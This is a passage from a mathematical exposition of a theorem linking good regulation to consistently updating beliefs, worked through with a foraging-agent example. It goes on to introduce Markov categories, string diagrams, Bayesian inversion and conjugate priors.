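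The R₆ interpretation would fail if the condition required the next belief to equal the exact posterior, even if it required this only for sensor values that the agent considers possible. Suppose ψ(tryL) contains any state with food on the left. Then a hit is possible, the exact posterior after it is {(L, 2)}, and the agent stays in tryL, so ψ(tryL) would have to be exactly {(L, 2)}. Suppose instead that ψ(tryL) is non-empty and contains only states with food on the right. Then every visit to the left patch would be a miss, and ψ(tryR) would contain only states with food on the right and a reserve of at most 1. But by the first argument with left and right swapped, ψ(tryR) would have to be {(R, 2)}, which is a contradiction. Without forgetting, therefore, the agent could only have beliefs that are certain or absurd.

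The smaller regulating set R₂ gives the certain ones:

ψ(tryL) = {(L, 2)} and ψ(tryR) = {(R, 2)}.

Here the agent knows exactly where the food is and that its reserve is full. After a hit, the posterior equals the belief held in the next state, so the agent forgets nothing. A miss is subjectively impossible in both states. If one occurred anyway, the agent would switch from being certain that the food is on the left to being certain that it is on the right. It would also remain certain that its reserve is full, although its own model implies that a miss uses up some of it. The condition permits this because it does not restrict beliefs after a subjectively impossible sensor value.

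The agent's states, actions and updates are the same in both interpretations. The interpretations differ because R₆ includes starting states in which the agent is about to visit the wrong patch, and R₂ does not. Another regulating set, consisting of (tryL, L, 1), (tryL, L, 2) and their mirror images, makes the agent certain of the food's location but not of the reserve. The regulating set that contains only (tryL, L, 2) makes the agent certain of everything in tryL and gives it the absurd belief in tryR, a state it could enter only after a miss.

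### False beliefs and false models

If the model is the true environment and the coupled system starts in R, all the agent's beliefs are true, because the system stays in R and ψ(x) contains every environment state that R pairs with x. If the system starts outside R, the agent's beliefs can be false even though its model is correct. For example, the largest regulating set for the agent that always goes left consists of (L, 1) and (L, 2), so in its only state the agent believes that the food is on the left and the reserve is not empty. If the food is actually on the right, every visit is a miss. Each miss is subjectively impossible, and the agent goes on believing that the food is on the left while the animal starves.

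The model can also be false, because the consistency condition involves the agent, the model and the belief map, but not the true environment. Virgo and colleagues want to allow for agents that are outside their natural environment, or that are wrong about how their environment behaves. The 2021 paper also leaves out the true environment, on the grounds that a system may reason correctly in one environment and then end up in another where the same inferences no longer hold. In one kind of interpretation it describes, the system treats its inputs as independent samples from a fixed distribution, though they may be correlated in ways that it cannot detect.

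An agent's beliefs can be true even when the model attributed to it is false. Suppose again that the food switches patches every three steps, but the observer still attributes to the agent a model in which the food never moves. If the agent starts at the correct patch with a full reserve, it misses once and then hits twice after each move of the food. Under the R₆ interpretation, its beliefs about the food and the reserve are always true. This is because the food moves only when the reserve is full, and the agent, having forgotten its earlier hits, always allows that the food might be in the other patch if the reserve is full. Under the R₂ interpretation, its beliefs are true on only one step in three. Just after the food moves, the agent is wrong about the location, and on the next step it is right about the location but wrong about the reserve.

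A consistent interpretation can also be far worse than this. One example uses a model with just two states, food on the left and food on the right, in which the food moves to whichever patch the animal has just searched without success. The observer reads the agent in tryL as certain that the food is on the right, and in tryR as certain that it is on the left. In tryL the agent expects a miss, after which the food would be on the left, and this matches its belief in tryR. The same argument holds with left and right swapped, so the map is consistent. If this agent is in the original environment, at a patch where it feeds on every step, each hit is subjectively impossible, and the agent remains certain that the food is in the other patch. The definition does not exclude this interpretation, so any reason to reject it has to come from elsewhere, for example from how badly the model predicts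 the agent's sensor values.

### Having a model and being a model

The neuroscientist Karl Friston, who proposed the free energy principle as a theory of how organisms persist, has written that an agent "does not have a model of its world—it is a model" (quoted in *Self-organization, free energy minimization, and optimal grip on a field of affordances*). Seth and Tsakiris (2018) distinguish having a model from being one. Virgo and colleagues adopt this distinction and place their own theorem on the "having" side, because it treats an agent's states as encoding prior beliefs.

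They place Conant and Ashby on the other side, where a model of a system must behave like a coarser copy of it. The intuition is that a controller has to behave like the system it controls in order to predict it. Baltieri and colleagues give a precise definition, which is simplest for systems without inputs. A system M is a model of a system W if there is a function μ from the states of W to the states of M that meets two conditions. Every state of M must correspond to at least one state of W, and letting W take a step and then applying μ must give the same result as applying μ first and then letting M take a step.

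For example, a wheel with seven positions that advances once a day is a model of the calendar. The function μ sends each date to its day of the week, and Wednesday follows Tuesday on both the calendar and the wheel. The wheel omits the month and year but still tracks the day of the week.

The function μ goes from the modelled system to the model, whereas a belief map goes from the agent's states to sets of environment states. Reading μ backwards turns it into a belief map. When the wheel shows Tuesday, we can read it as believing only that today is a Tuesday. Baltieri and colleagues show that, for systems without inputs, such beliefs always update consistently, so a system that is a model in their sense also has a consistently updating belief map. They also note that the beliefs of different model states never overlap, because μ sends each state of the modelled system to only one state of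 the model.

The forager's beliefs under R₆ overlap. Both ψ(tryL) and ψ(tryR) contain (L, 2), because the food can be on the left with the reserve full whichever patch the agent is about to visit. No function from environment states to agent states can describe this relationship, so the agent has a model of its environment without being a coarser copy of it. Under R₂ the beliefs don't overlap, and the agent is also a copy of the environment, but only trivially, because the food, the reserve and the agent never change within that set.

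*On Bayesian mechanics*, a work on the free energy principle, uses the words differently. In one sense it describes, saying that a system "is a model" is shorthand for saying that the system instantiates the statistical relations that the theory's generative model describes. Virgo and colleagues concede that someone could classify their theory under "being" in Seth and Tsakiris's terms, since the model belongs to a stance that an observer takes towards the system and is not a property of the system alone.

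## The theorem and its proof

Consistency limits how an agent's beliefs may change, but not whether the agent succeeds. To connect beliefs to success, Virgo and colleagues also attribute a goal to the agent and ask whether its beliefs in each state imply that it is meeting that goal. Their theorem is that this subjective kind of regulation is equivalent to the objective kind, in which the coupled system never leaves the good set.

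### Regulation from the agent's point of view

The *normative map* φ assigns to each agent state x a set φ(x) ⊆ Z, the environment states in which the agent meets its goal. If φ(x) is all of Z, the agent meets its goal just by being in state x, whatever the environment is doing. If φ(x) is empty, the agent has failed as soon as it enters x. Unlike ψ, the map φ doesn't have to obey any consistency condition. The forager's goal is to keep its reserve from running out, so

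φ(tryL) = φ(tryR) = {(L, 1), (L, 2), (R, 1), (R, 2)}.

Given a model (Z, f), a consistent belief map ψ and a normative map φ, the agent is a *subjective good regulator* if

- ψ(x) ⊆ φ(x) for every agent state x, and
- ψ(x₀) is non-empty for at least one agent state x₀.

The first condition requires the agent to meet its goal in every environment state that it considers possible. The second excludes agents whose beliefs are absurd in every state.

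The first condition concerns only the present moment, but consistency extends it to the future. Suppose the agent starts in x₀, and take any environment state z that it considers possible. After the action r(x₀), the model gives a next state z′ and a sensor value s, and

z′ ∈ update(ψ(x₀), r(x₀), s) ⊆ ψ(u(x₀, s)) ⊆ φ(u(x₀, s)).

So the agent still meets its goal after the step, and the same reasoning applies to the step after that. According to the agent's beliefs, its actions will therefore keep it successful forever. Biehl and Virgo's earlier work was stricter, requiring the agent to take the action that an optimal policy prescribes for the belief attributed to it. A subjective good regulator need not take the best available action, provided that none of the possibilities it considers leads to failure.

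This definition does not refer to the true environment, so the agent that always goes left is still a subjective good regulator even when the animal starves because the food is on the right.

### The lemma

To relate beliefs to what actually happens, let the model be the true environment (Y, e). For any subset R of X × Y, let ψ(x) = { y ∈ Y : (x, y) ∈ R }. The lemma is that R is forward-closed if and only if ψ is a consistent belief map.

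The proof starts from the definition of a forward-closed set and rewrites it until it becomes the definition of consistency.

1. R is forward-closed if, for every pair (x, y) in R, the next pair (u(x, s), y′) is also in R, where (y′, s) = e(y, r(x)).
2. By the definition of ψ, a pair (x, y) is in R exactly when y is in ψ(x). The condition therefore becomes that, for every x and every y in ψ(x), the state y′ is in ψ(u(x, s)), where again (y′, s) = e(y, r(x)).
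3. In step 2, s is the one sensor value that y produces. We can let s range over all of S by requiring, for every x, every y in ψ(x) and every s, that { y′ : (y′, s) = e(y, r(x)) } ⊆ ψ(u(x, s)). For the value that y produces, the set on the left has one member, and the inclusion repeats step 2. For every other value the set is empty, and the inclusion holds automatically.
4. Now fix x and s, and let y vary over ψ(x). Each of the sets in step 3 lies inside ψ(u(x, s)) exactly when their union does. The union is { y′ : (y′, s) = e(y, r(x)) for some y in ψ(x) }, which is update(ψ(x), r(x), s). So the condition is that update(ψ(x), r(x), s) ⊆ ψ(u(x, s)) for every x and s, and this is the definition of consistency.

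Each step replaces a condition with an equivalent one, so the argument works in both directions. If ψ(x) is empty for some x, any requirement on "every y in ψ(x)" holds automatically.

Steps 1 and 2 follow one environment state at a time, from the point of view of someone who could see the whole coupled system. Step 4 takes the agent's point of view. It fixes the agent's state and the sensor value, which are what the agent has access to, and collects all the environment states compatible with them. The lemma connects these two points of view.

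Consistency fails when a set is not forward-closed. In the foraging example, the good set G is not forward-closed, because (tryR, L, 1) leads to (tryL, L, 0). If we derive a belief map from G anyway, the agent in tryR believes only that its reserve is not empty. After a miss, the exact posterior is {(L, 0), (L, 1)}, since the reserve might have been 1 or 2 before the visit. But the belief in the next state, tryL, leaves out (L, 0), the environment state that the system reaches when it leaves G, so the agent has dropped a possibility without evidence against it. Deleting (tryR, L, 1) and its mirror image from G restores consistency and gives R₆.

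### Matching the two definitions

The theorem concerns an agent, an environment, and two subsets G and R of X × Y. Define ψ from R as before, and define φ from G in the same way:

φ(x) = { y ∈ Y : (x, y) is in G }.

According to the theorem, R is a regulating set for the good set G exactly when ψ and φ make the agent a subjective good regulator with (Y, e) as its model. Each definition has three conditions, and the proof pairs them off:

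| Condition on R | Condition on ψ and φ | The forager with R₆ |
|---|---|---|
| R is forward-closed | ψ is consistent | Every exact posterior lies within the next belief |
| R is non-empty | ψ(x₀) is non-empty for some x₀ | ψ(tryL) and ψ(tryR) have three members each |
| R ⊆ G | ψ(x) ⊆ φ(x) for every x | Neither belief includes an empty reserve |

The first row is the lemma. The second holds because R contains a pair (x, y) exactly when ψ(x) contains y, so R has a member if and only if some ψ(x) does. In the third row, both conditions mean that every pair in R is also in G.

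The fifteen regulating sets therefore correspond to exactly fifteen ways of reading the forager as a subjective good regulator of its true environment with this goal. R₆ contains the other fourteen sets, so it gives the forager the weakest beliefs. Under R₆, the forager allows every possibility that it allows under any of the other readings.

The theorem also covers agents that regulate themselves. If we draw the boundary around the whole animal, the agent's states are pairs such as (tryL, 2), and the environment is just the location of the food, L or R. Then φ is {L, R} when the reserve is 1 or 2, and empty when it is 0. The same six coupled states give the following beliefs:

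| Reserve | Belief when about to visit the left | Belief when about to visit the right |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | {L, R} | {L, R} |
| 1 | {L} | {R} |
| 0 | none (absurd) | none (absurd) |

When its reserve is full, the animal believes the food could be in either patch. After a miss, it has a reserve of 1 and is certain that the food is in the other patch. The animal has beliefs about the outside world even though its goal concerns only its own body. Virgo and colleagues conclude informally that anything able to regulate itself well must have a model of the world around it.

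The theorem is an equivalence, so beliefs of this kind also guarantee regulation. Suppose an observer has found a consistent belief map ψ about the true environment that makes the agent a subjective good regulator. Then the pairs (x, y) with y in ψ(x) form a regulating set. If the agent's belief is true at the start, it stays true, and the agent meets its goal forever. The 1970 theorem has no such converse. In the heating example, the inert regulator's response is a function of the weather, as that theorem's notion of a model requires, but this regulator has the highest entropy of the five.

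The guarantee applies to whichever environment the model describes. Virgo and colleagues point out that this environment, (Y, e), need not be the agent's actual one, since an observer may be considering how the agent would fare elsewhere.

Robot designers had already used this direction of the lemma to build machines. *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling, 1990) includes a 1989 paper in which Rosenschein lets the designer decide what each internal state of a machine means. The designer combines the meaning of the current state with that of the input, works out what must hold one step later, and picks a next state whose meaning follows from this. Rosenschein proves by induction that if the first state's meaning is true and the inputs are reliable, the meaning of every later state is true. The 2025 lemma starts from a finished agent instead of a design,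 and adds the other direction, from a forward-closed set to consistent beliefs.

The rule for reading beliefs off R also has a precedent in Kaelbling and Rosenschein's *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents*, where a machine variable carries the information that p if p is true in every possible world state in which the variable has its current value. If the possible world states are the pairs in R, the strongest information that the agent's state x carries about the environment is that the environment's state is in ψ(x).

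### One starting state for several environments

If an agent must succeed in several environments without being told which one it is in, a single agent state x₀ must work for every label i. The regulating set then contains a pair (x₀, (i, y)) for each i, so ψ(x₀) contains at least one state from each environment. The observer therefore reads the agent as initially unsure of its environment. This conclusion follows directly from the theorem of Virgo and colleagues, though they don't draw it. By contrast, the agent that never switches patches needs a different starting state for each location of the food, and the observer can read it as certain of the location from the start.

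An agent that succeeds everywhere has to start out uncertain, but it need not end up knowing the label. For the animal that includes its own reserve, the label is the location of the food, and with a full reserve the animal considers both locations possible. If it finds food at once, its belief doesn't change, and it remains unsure of the location forever. If it misses, it becomes certain, but it becomes unsure again once it has eaten.

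An animal does have to know where the food is when its next action depends on it. Suppose that any animal in this environment, however complicated its internal workings, had a state with a reserve of 1 in which its belief included both L and R. Its state determines which patch it visits. If the food were in the other patch, the reserve would fall to 0, so one of the two pairs of animal state and food location would lead out of G, and the set R that defines these beliefs would not be a regulating set. In general, if an agent in state x needs one action to stay in R when the environment is in y, and a different action when it is in y′, then ψ(x) cannot contain both y and y′.

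Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove a probabilistic result of this kind. Their agent knows its goal and observes the current state, but nobody tells it which of several domains it is in, and it acts on a memory of what has happened so far. They consider two domains that share a state where the agent must choose differently. In each domain, every sufficiently good policy reaches this state at a particular time with probability at least ρ, and the right actions there are better than all others by at least ε_gap. The two domains have no right action in common. If the agent's policy falls short of the best achievable value by at most ε_opt in every domain, then the distributions of its memory at the shared state must differ between the two domains by at least

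1 − ε_opt / (ρ γ^t₁ ε_gap) − ε_opt / (ρ γ^t₂ ε_gap).

Here t₁ and t₂ are the times at which the agent reaches the state in each domain, and γ is its discount factor per step. The difference is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. With ρ = 1, γ = 0.9, both times equal to 2, a gap of 1 and a shortfall of 0.1, the distance is at least 0.75. If the shortfall is 0 instead, the distance is 1, so the agent's memory must separate the domains completely.

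Unlike the deterministic theorem, this result allows for chance and imperfect performance. But it assumes that the agent reaches the shared state in both domains, and the foraging animal doesn't. If it starts with a full reserve and tries the left patch first, its reserve falls to 1 only when the food is on the right.

### Is it only a change of notation?

A natural objection is that the theorem has little content. A subset of X × Y and a function from X to subsets of Y record the same information. The first lists pairs, and the second groups them by their first member. Virgo and colleagues describe ψ and φ as R and G "in disguise", and the second and third rows of the matching table amount to no more than this. On this view, they divide a regulating set into slices, call the slices beliefs, and conclude that the agent has beliefs. Nobody appears to have published this objection to the 2025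 theorem.

The first row is more than a translation, because the update rule is motivated without reference to a regulating set. It comes from asking how a person would reason if they knew the environment's dynamics, the action and the sensor value. The slices of an arbitrary subset of X × Y need not obey this rule, as the example of G shows. They obey it exactly when the system can never leave the subset. So the lemma, despite its short proof, shows that two separately motivated conditions are equivalent, one about where the coupled system goes and the other about what it is reasonable to infer.

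The lemma depends on the update rule allowing forgetting. Without that, it would be false, since R₆ is forward-closed but its beliefs are not exact posteriors. A reader might therefore suspect that Virgo and colleagues chose the rule to make the lemma true. The work of Rosenschein and Kaelbling gives some reason to doubt this. Rosenschein's construction also lets a machine move to a state whose meaning is weaker than the evidence supports, because a machine with limited storage can't represent every condition exactly, so the looser rule had a practical use decades before this theorem. Still, the rule requires only that the agent never rule out a possibility without evidence, not that it make good use of the evidence it gets.

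A more serious limitation is that the lemma does not establish that the agent *needs* beliefs. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) makes this distinction about classical results on planning under uncertainty, which establish that an optimal controller can work by tracking beliefs, but not that a successful agent has to. To prove that belief-like memory is necessary, Nayebi makes agents bet on the outcomes of prescribed sequences of actions. Suppose an event has probability 3/4 after one history and 1/4 after another. An agent whose memory is the same after both must have the same probability of betting on the event in each case. Nayebi measures regret as the fraction of the best achievable success probability that the agent gives up. However this agent bets, its regret averages 1/3 over the two histories. An agent with lower average regret must have memory that distinguishes them.

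By this standard, the 2025 theorem is closer to the classical results. It goes further by covering every successful agent, whereas they construct one particular controller, but it doesn't require any agent to distinguish one history from another. Even an agent with a single state and a belief that never changes qualifies. The argument about the animal with a reserve of 1 establishes that the agent has to distinguish two situations, but that need comes from the task, and one can prove it from R and G alone, without mentioning beliefs.

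## String diagrams and Markov categories

Virgo and colleagues prove their theorem with ordinary sets and functions. Much of their related work uses Markov categories, a more general language in which one definition can cover both sets of possibilities and probability distributions. People usually calculate in this language with string diagrams, in which boxes represent processes and wires carry values between them.

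### One step of the loop as a diagram

As before, the coupled system's update is

h(x, y) = (u(x, s), y′), where (y′, s) = e(y, r(x)).

Virgo and colleagues also give it as a string diagram, which reads from left to right:

```
                             ┌───┐
X ──●────────────────────────┤   │
    │                        │ u ├─── X
    │  ┌───┐     ┌───┐       │   │
    └──┤ r ├──A──┤   ├───S───┤   │
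       └───┘     │ e │       └───┘
Y ───────────────┤   ├─────────────── Y
                 └───┘
```

Each wire is labelled with the set its values come from. The agent's state enters at the top left and the environment's state at the bottom left. The dot copies the agent's state. One copy goes into r, whose output goes into e together with the environment's state. The sensor value from e and the other copy of the agent's state both go into u. If the foraging animal visits the right-hand patch while the food is on the left, the wire A carries "right" and the wire S carries "miss".

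The dot is there because the formula uses x twice, once in r(x) and once in u(x, s). The diagram also makes it easy to see what can affect what. The only path from the environment's state to u, for example, goes through the wire S. (The diagram puts the inputs and outputs of e in the opposite order from the formula, to keep the wires from crossing.)

### Wires and boxes

A *category* consists of objects, arrows between objects, and a rule for composing arrows. An arrow f: A → B has a source A and a target B. If the target of f is the source of another arrow g: B → C, the two have a composite f ; g: A → C, which means f followed by g. (Many authors write it as g ∘ f.) Composition has to obey two laws:

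- (f ; g) ; k = f ; (g ; k), so brackets don't matter;
- every object A has an identity arrow id_A that changes nothing, so id_A ; f = f = f ; id_B.

Sets and functions form a category called Set. In a string diagram, wires represent objects and boxes represent arrows, and joining the output of one box to the input of the next represents composition. Diagrams satisfy the associativity and identity laws automatically, because a row of boxes has no brackets and an identity arrow is a plain wire.

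A *symmetric monoidal category* also allows boxes to sit side by side. Any two objects A and B have a combined object A ⊗ B, drawn as two parallel wires. In Set, this is the set A × B of pairs. Two arrows f: A → B and g: C → D have a parallel composite f ⊗ g: A ⊗ C → B ⊗ D, which applies each arrow to its own wire. There is also a swap from A ⊗ B to B ⊗ A, drawn as two crossing wires, and a unit object I, drawn as no wire. In Set, I is a set with a single element, since pairing a value with that element adds no information.

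Among the laws for parallel composition is the interchange law,

(f ; g) ⊗ (k ; l) = (f ⊗ k) ; (g ⊗ l).

The two sides are different formulas, but they have the same diagram, with f and g on the upper wire and k and l on the lower one. Cho and Jacobs (2017), in *Disintegration and Bayesian Inversion via String Diagrams*, cite a theorem that an equation between composites follows from the laws of symmetric monoidal categories if and only if its two sides have the same diagram. Two diagrams count as the same if they contain the same boxes with the same connections, wherever the boxes are on the page. An equation can therefore be proved by sliding boxes around without cutting any wires.

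Written out as a composite, with the wires of e in the order of the diagram, the coupled update is

h = (copy_X ⊗ id_Y) ; (id_X ⊗ r ⊗ id_Y) ; (id_X ⊗ e) ; (u ⊗ id_Y).

Most of this formula keeps track of wires on which nothing is happening.

### Copying and deleting

The formula also uses an arrow copy_X, for the dot in the diagram, which a symmetric monoidal category need not have. A *Markov category* is a symmetric monoidal category in which every object X has an arrow copy_X: X → X ⊗ X and an arrow del_X: X → I, which throws its input away. They have to satisfy these laws:

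- copy ; (del ⊗ id) = id = copy ; (id ⊗ del). Making a copy and deleting either one changes nothing.
- copy ; swap = copy. The two copies are interchangeable.
- copy ; (copy ⊗ id) = copy ; (id ⊗ copy). To make three copies, one can copy either of the first two.
- Copying or deleting a pair amounts to copying or deleting each of its members.
- f ; del = del, for every arrow f. Deleting the output of a process is the same as deleting its input.

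The last law is there because a process should make no difference if nobody uses its result. If someone flips a coin and discards the result without telling anyone, then for everyone else it is as if the flip never happened. In a diagram, we can therefore erase any box whose outputs are all deleted immediately.

The law fails for processes that sometimes produce no output, because after deleting the output we would still know there had been one. *Partializations of Markov categories* (Shah Mohammed, 2025) gives the example of taking the long-run average of an infinite sequence of numbers, where the average may not converge. Such partly defined processes need a wider class of categories that satisfy all the laws except the last. Cho and Jacobs call these CD-categories, for "copy/discard", and call a process *causal* if it obeys the last law.

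Cho and Jacobs call a Markov category an "affine CD-category". The name "Markov category" comes from Fritz (2019), *A synthetic approach to Markov kernels*, and refers to Markov kernels, which are functions with random outputs. Fritz credits earlier versions of the idea to Golubtsov and to Fong's work on Bayesian networks. According to Comfort and Lemay (2025), *From Moore-Penrose to Markov via Gauss*, categorical research on probability began decades before Cho and Jacobs's paper but only took off with it.

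### Deterministic processes

The laws do not include a rule for copying that matches the rule for deleting. Such a rule would make copying the output of a process equivalent to copying its input and running the process separately on each copy:

```
           ┌─── Y           ┌──[ f ]── Y
X ──[ f ]──●        =   X ──●
           └─── Y           └──[ f ]── Y
```

Every function in Set satisfies this equation, but a coin flip does not. A flip needs no input, so it is a process from I to {H, T}. Flipping a fair coin once and copying the result gives HH or TT, with probability 1/2 each. Flipping it twice gives HH, HT, TH or TT, with probability 1/4 each.

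Fritz calls a process *deterministic* if it satisfies the equation. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability q. Copying the result of one flip gives HH with probability q, while flipping twice gives HH with probability q². These are equal only if q is 0 or 1, so the coin is deterministic exactly when its result is certain. The definition excludes randomness without using the concept of probability. Baltieri and colleagues draw deterministic processes as square boxes and other processes as boxes with a curved right edge.

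The copied flip and the double flip also show why probability needs more than the structure of Set. In both processes, if we delete one result, the other is heads with probability 1/2. The two processes therefore have the same *marginals*, meaning the distributions of the separate outputs, and differ only in how the outputs are correlated. In Set, however, a function that returns a pair is determined by the two functions that return its members. Set is a Markov category, but Fritz regards categories like it as uninteresting examples because they have no such correlations.

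### Probabilities and possibilities

In the Markov category *FinStoch*, the objects are finite sets. A process f: X → Y assigns a probability f(y | x) to each output y for each input x, and for any given x these probabilities add up to 1. The rule for sequential composition is

(f ; g)(z | x) = Σ_y g(z | y) f(y | x).

Sequential composition adds up the probabilities of all the ways to get from x to z. Parallel composition multiplies the probabilities, because the two processes run independently. Copying sends x to (x, x) with probability 1. A process from I to X is a probability distribution on X. The law for deletion holds because the probabilities add up to 1.

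In *Rel⁺*, the objects are sets of any size, and a process f: X → Y assigns a non-empty set f(x) ⊆ Y of possible outputs to each input x. The composite of f and g is

(f ; g)(x) = { z : z is in g(y) for some y in f(x) }.

In Rel⁺, running f and g in parallel can produce any pair of a possible output of f and a possible output of g. A process from I to X is a non-empty subset of X. The deletion law holds because the sets of possible outputs are never empty. In both categories, the deterministic processes are the ordinary functions. A coin flip in Rel⁺ is not deterministic, because copying the result of one flip gives {HH, TT}, while flipping twice gives all four pairs. The two procedures give the same set only if the coin has just one possible result.

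Suppose that someone flips either a fair coin or one with two heads, and a witness reports the result. The witness always recognises heads but mistakes tails for heads one time in five. Let f be the flip and g the report. When the coin is fair, the probability of a report of "heads" is

(f ; g)("heads" | fair) = 1 × 1/2 + 1/5 × 1/2 = 3/5.

In Rel⁺ the same composite is the union of g(H) = {"heads"} and g(T) = {"heads", "tails"}, so both reports are possible. The full calculation is:

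| Process | Input | In FinStoch | In Rel⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | fair | H 1/2, T 1/2 | {H, T} |
| f | two-headed | H 1 | {H} |
| g | H | "heads" 1 | {"heads"} |
| g | T | "heads" 1/5, "tails" 4/5 | {"heads", "tails"} |
| f ; g | fair | "heads" 3/5, "tails" 2/5 | {"heads", "tails"} |
| f ; g | two-headed | "heads" 1 | {"heads"} |

In every row, the last column contains the outcomes that have positive probability in the column before it. This holds by construction for f and g, but needs an argument for the composite. The sum Σ_y g(z | y) f(y | x) has no negative terms, so it is positive exactly when f(y | x) and g(z | y) are both positive for some y, which is the composition rule of Rel⁺. Composing and then discarding the numbers therefore gives the same result as discarding the numbers and then composing. The same is true of parallel composition, because a product of probabilities is positive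 exactly when both factors are.

A *functor* is a translation between categories that preserves composition and identities. *Absolute continuity, supports and idempotent splitting in categorical probability* (2023) describes the functor from FinStoch to Rel⁺ as giving each process its "possibilistic shadow", and extends it to other Markov categories that satisfy certain conditions. The extension takes some care because individual values can all have probability 0, as they do under a normal distribution.

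The translation loses information, since every coin that can land either way is sent to the same relation. Giving all possible outputs equal probability turns relations back into probabilities, but does not respect composition. In the example, assigning probabilities to each step and then composing gives a report of "heads" with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4, whereas composing first in Rel⁺ leaves two possible reports, which then get probability 1/2 each.

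### Bayesian inversion

Suppose p is a distribution on X and f is a process from X to Y. In the example, p could give the chances that the coin is fair or two-headed before the flip. A *Bayesian inverse* of f with respect to p is a process f†: Y → X that satisfies

```
          ┌─────────── X                        ┌──[ f† ]── X
[ p ]──X──●                =   [ p ]──[ f ]──Y──●
          └──[ f ]──── Y                        └────────── Y
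```

*A categorical account of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm* (Cornish and Wang, 2026) explains the left-hand side as a recipe for sampling. We draw x from p, run f on it to get y, and report both. On the right-hand side, we produce y in the same way, but discard x and use f† to guess it from y. The equation requires the pairs from the two recipes to have the same joint distribution. In the example, someone who sees only the flips has to guess the coin so that the pairs of guess and flip have the same distribution as the real pairs of coin and flip.

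In FinStoch, the equation becomes

p(x) f(y | x) = P(y) f†(x | y), where P(y) = Σ_x′ p(x′) f(y | x′).

If P(y) is positive, we can divide by it and get Bayes' rule:

f†(x | y) = p(x) f(y | x) / P(y).

If the coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, for example, P(H) = 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 = 3/4. The probability that the coin is fair is (1/4) / (3/4) = 1/3 after heads and 1 after tails.

In Rel⁺, p is the set of values of x that are possible at the start. The diagram then requires that, for every y that can occur,

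f†(y) = { x in p : y is in f(x) }.

This set contains the initial possibilities that could have produced y. If both coins are possible at first, both remain possible after heads, but only the fair coin remains possible after tails. These are the coins with nonzero probability in the probabilistic answers. The rule for updating the forager's beliefs also eliminates possibilities in this way, but it has to allow for changes in the environment's state as well. This requires *Bayesian filtering*, which uses a slightly different diagram.

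Both categories always contain a Bayesian inverse, for any p and f. The formulas define f† for every y that can occur, and for any other y its value is arbitrary. Suppose p makes it certain that the coin is two-headed. Tails then has probability 0, so when y is tails, both sides of the equation in FinStoch are 0 whatever f† is. To be a process in the category, f† must still return some distribution for tails, or in Rel⁺ some non-empty set, but every choice satisfies the equation. So there are many inverses, which differ only on observations that cannot occur under p and f. Cho and Jacobs call two processes "almost equal" when they differ only on inputs of probability 0, and can express this relation as an equation between diagrams.

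Fritz proves that any interesting Markov category has the same ambiguity. The proof concerns *conditionals*, which are more general than Bayesian inverses. For a process with input a and two outputs, a conditional takes a and the first output and produces the second, preserving the outputs' joint behaviour. A Markov category in which every such process has a conditional also has all Bayesian inverses.

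Copying takes y and returns two copies of it. A conditional for this process receives the original y and the first copy, and must produce the second copy. It can return either input, since the two are equal. If conditionals were unique, returning the first member of a pair would therefore be the same process as returning the second, even for pairs whose members differ. Given any two processes f and g from X to Y, we could copy the input, apply f to one copy and g to the other, and keep only one result. Keeping the first result gives f, because deleting the output of g is the same as deleting its input, and keeping the second similarly gives g. Hence f = g, so conditionals can be unique only in a category where any two processes with the same source and target are equal.

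Not every Markov category has all Bayesian inverses. Cho and Jacobs point out that an inverse may not exist for probability on general measurable spaces, some of which are very irregular. Inverses always exist on standard Borel spaces, which include the real line.

### One proof for every Markov category

Anything that follows from the laws of Markov categories alone holds in all of them at once. Cornish and Wang give a good example from their study of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a widely used method for sampling from complicated probability distributions. Let P be a process from X to itself, and μ a distribution on X. The process is *reversible* if the joint distribution of the state before and the state after one step stays the same when we swap the two:

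μ ; copy ; (id ⊗ P) = μ ; copy ; (P ⊗ id).

Cornish and Wang prove that every reversible process leaves μ unchanged. To do so, they delete the first output on both sides. On the left, this removes one of the two copies and leaves μ ; P. On the right, deleting the output of P is the same as deleting its input, so P disappears and μ remains. Therefore μ ; P = μ.

A lone chess king moving at random to a neighbouring square gives an example of this in FinStoch. The king has 3 possible moves from a corner, 5 from any other edge square, and 8 from each remaining square, for a total of 420 across the board. Suppose the probability of starting on a square is proportional to the number of moves available there, so each corner has probability 3/420. Each move then has probability 1/420, as does its reverse, so the process is reversible. By the theorem, the king's position has the same distribution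 before and after the move.

In Rel⁺, we ignore the probabilities and suppose only that the king could be on any square. The king can undo any move, so the process is again reversible, and the theorem implies that the king could still be on any square after the move. Both conclusions are easy to check directly, but the diagram proof establishes them together and also covers continuous distributions without integrals.

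Fritz uses the same approach to prove versions of several classical theorems of statistics. He compares working directly with measure theory, the usual foundation of probability, to programming in machine code. The theorems also apply to new examples once someone has checked that they satisfy the laws. For example, Comfort and Lemay start from a Markov category in which each process applies a linear transformation and adds normally distributed noise. They construct versions of it for complex numbers and quaternions, and prove that these have conditionals too.

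Some proofs, however, need more than the basic laws, so they apply only to categories with the extra structure. Cornish and Wang could state the general properties of sampling algorithms in any Markov category, but they could not analyse the whole Metropolis–Hastings step, which either accepts a proposed move or stays where it is. To combine the two cases, they had to use CD-categories and introduce a way of adding processes together.

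## Bayesian filtering and how far the theorem fits a Markov category

Bayesian inversion is enough for beliefs about something fixed, such as which of two coins a person is flipping. But an agent's surroundings usually change while it observes them, so its beliefs have to track those changes too. In 2021, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor defined what it means for a machine's states to represent such beliefs, and their definition makes sense in any Markov category. The 2025 theorem grew out of this definition but differs from it in ways that make one extension of the theorem easy and another hard.

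### Conjugate priors

Suppose someone wants to learn the bias of a coin, meaning its probability z of landing heads. A belief about z is a probability density on the numbers from 0 to 1, and storing an arbitrary density would take infinitely many numbers. But suppose the density is proportional to

z^(i−1) (1 − z)^(j−1)

for positive whole numbers i and j. Bayes' rule multiplies it by z after heads and by 1 − z after tails. The result has the same form, with i or j increased by 1, so the person only has to store two counts. Statisticians call a family of priors with this property *conjugate* to the model of the data.

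The general definition has three parts. A process g: Z → S gives the distribution of the observation s for each value of the hidden variable z. A process ψ: X → Z gives one prior for each parameter x. The family ψ is a conjugate prior to g if some deterministic process u: X ⊗ S → X turns the parameter of each prior into the parameter of the posterior. For finite sets, this means that

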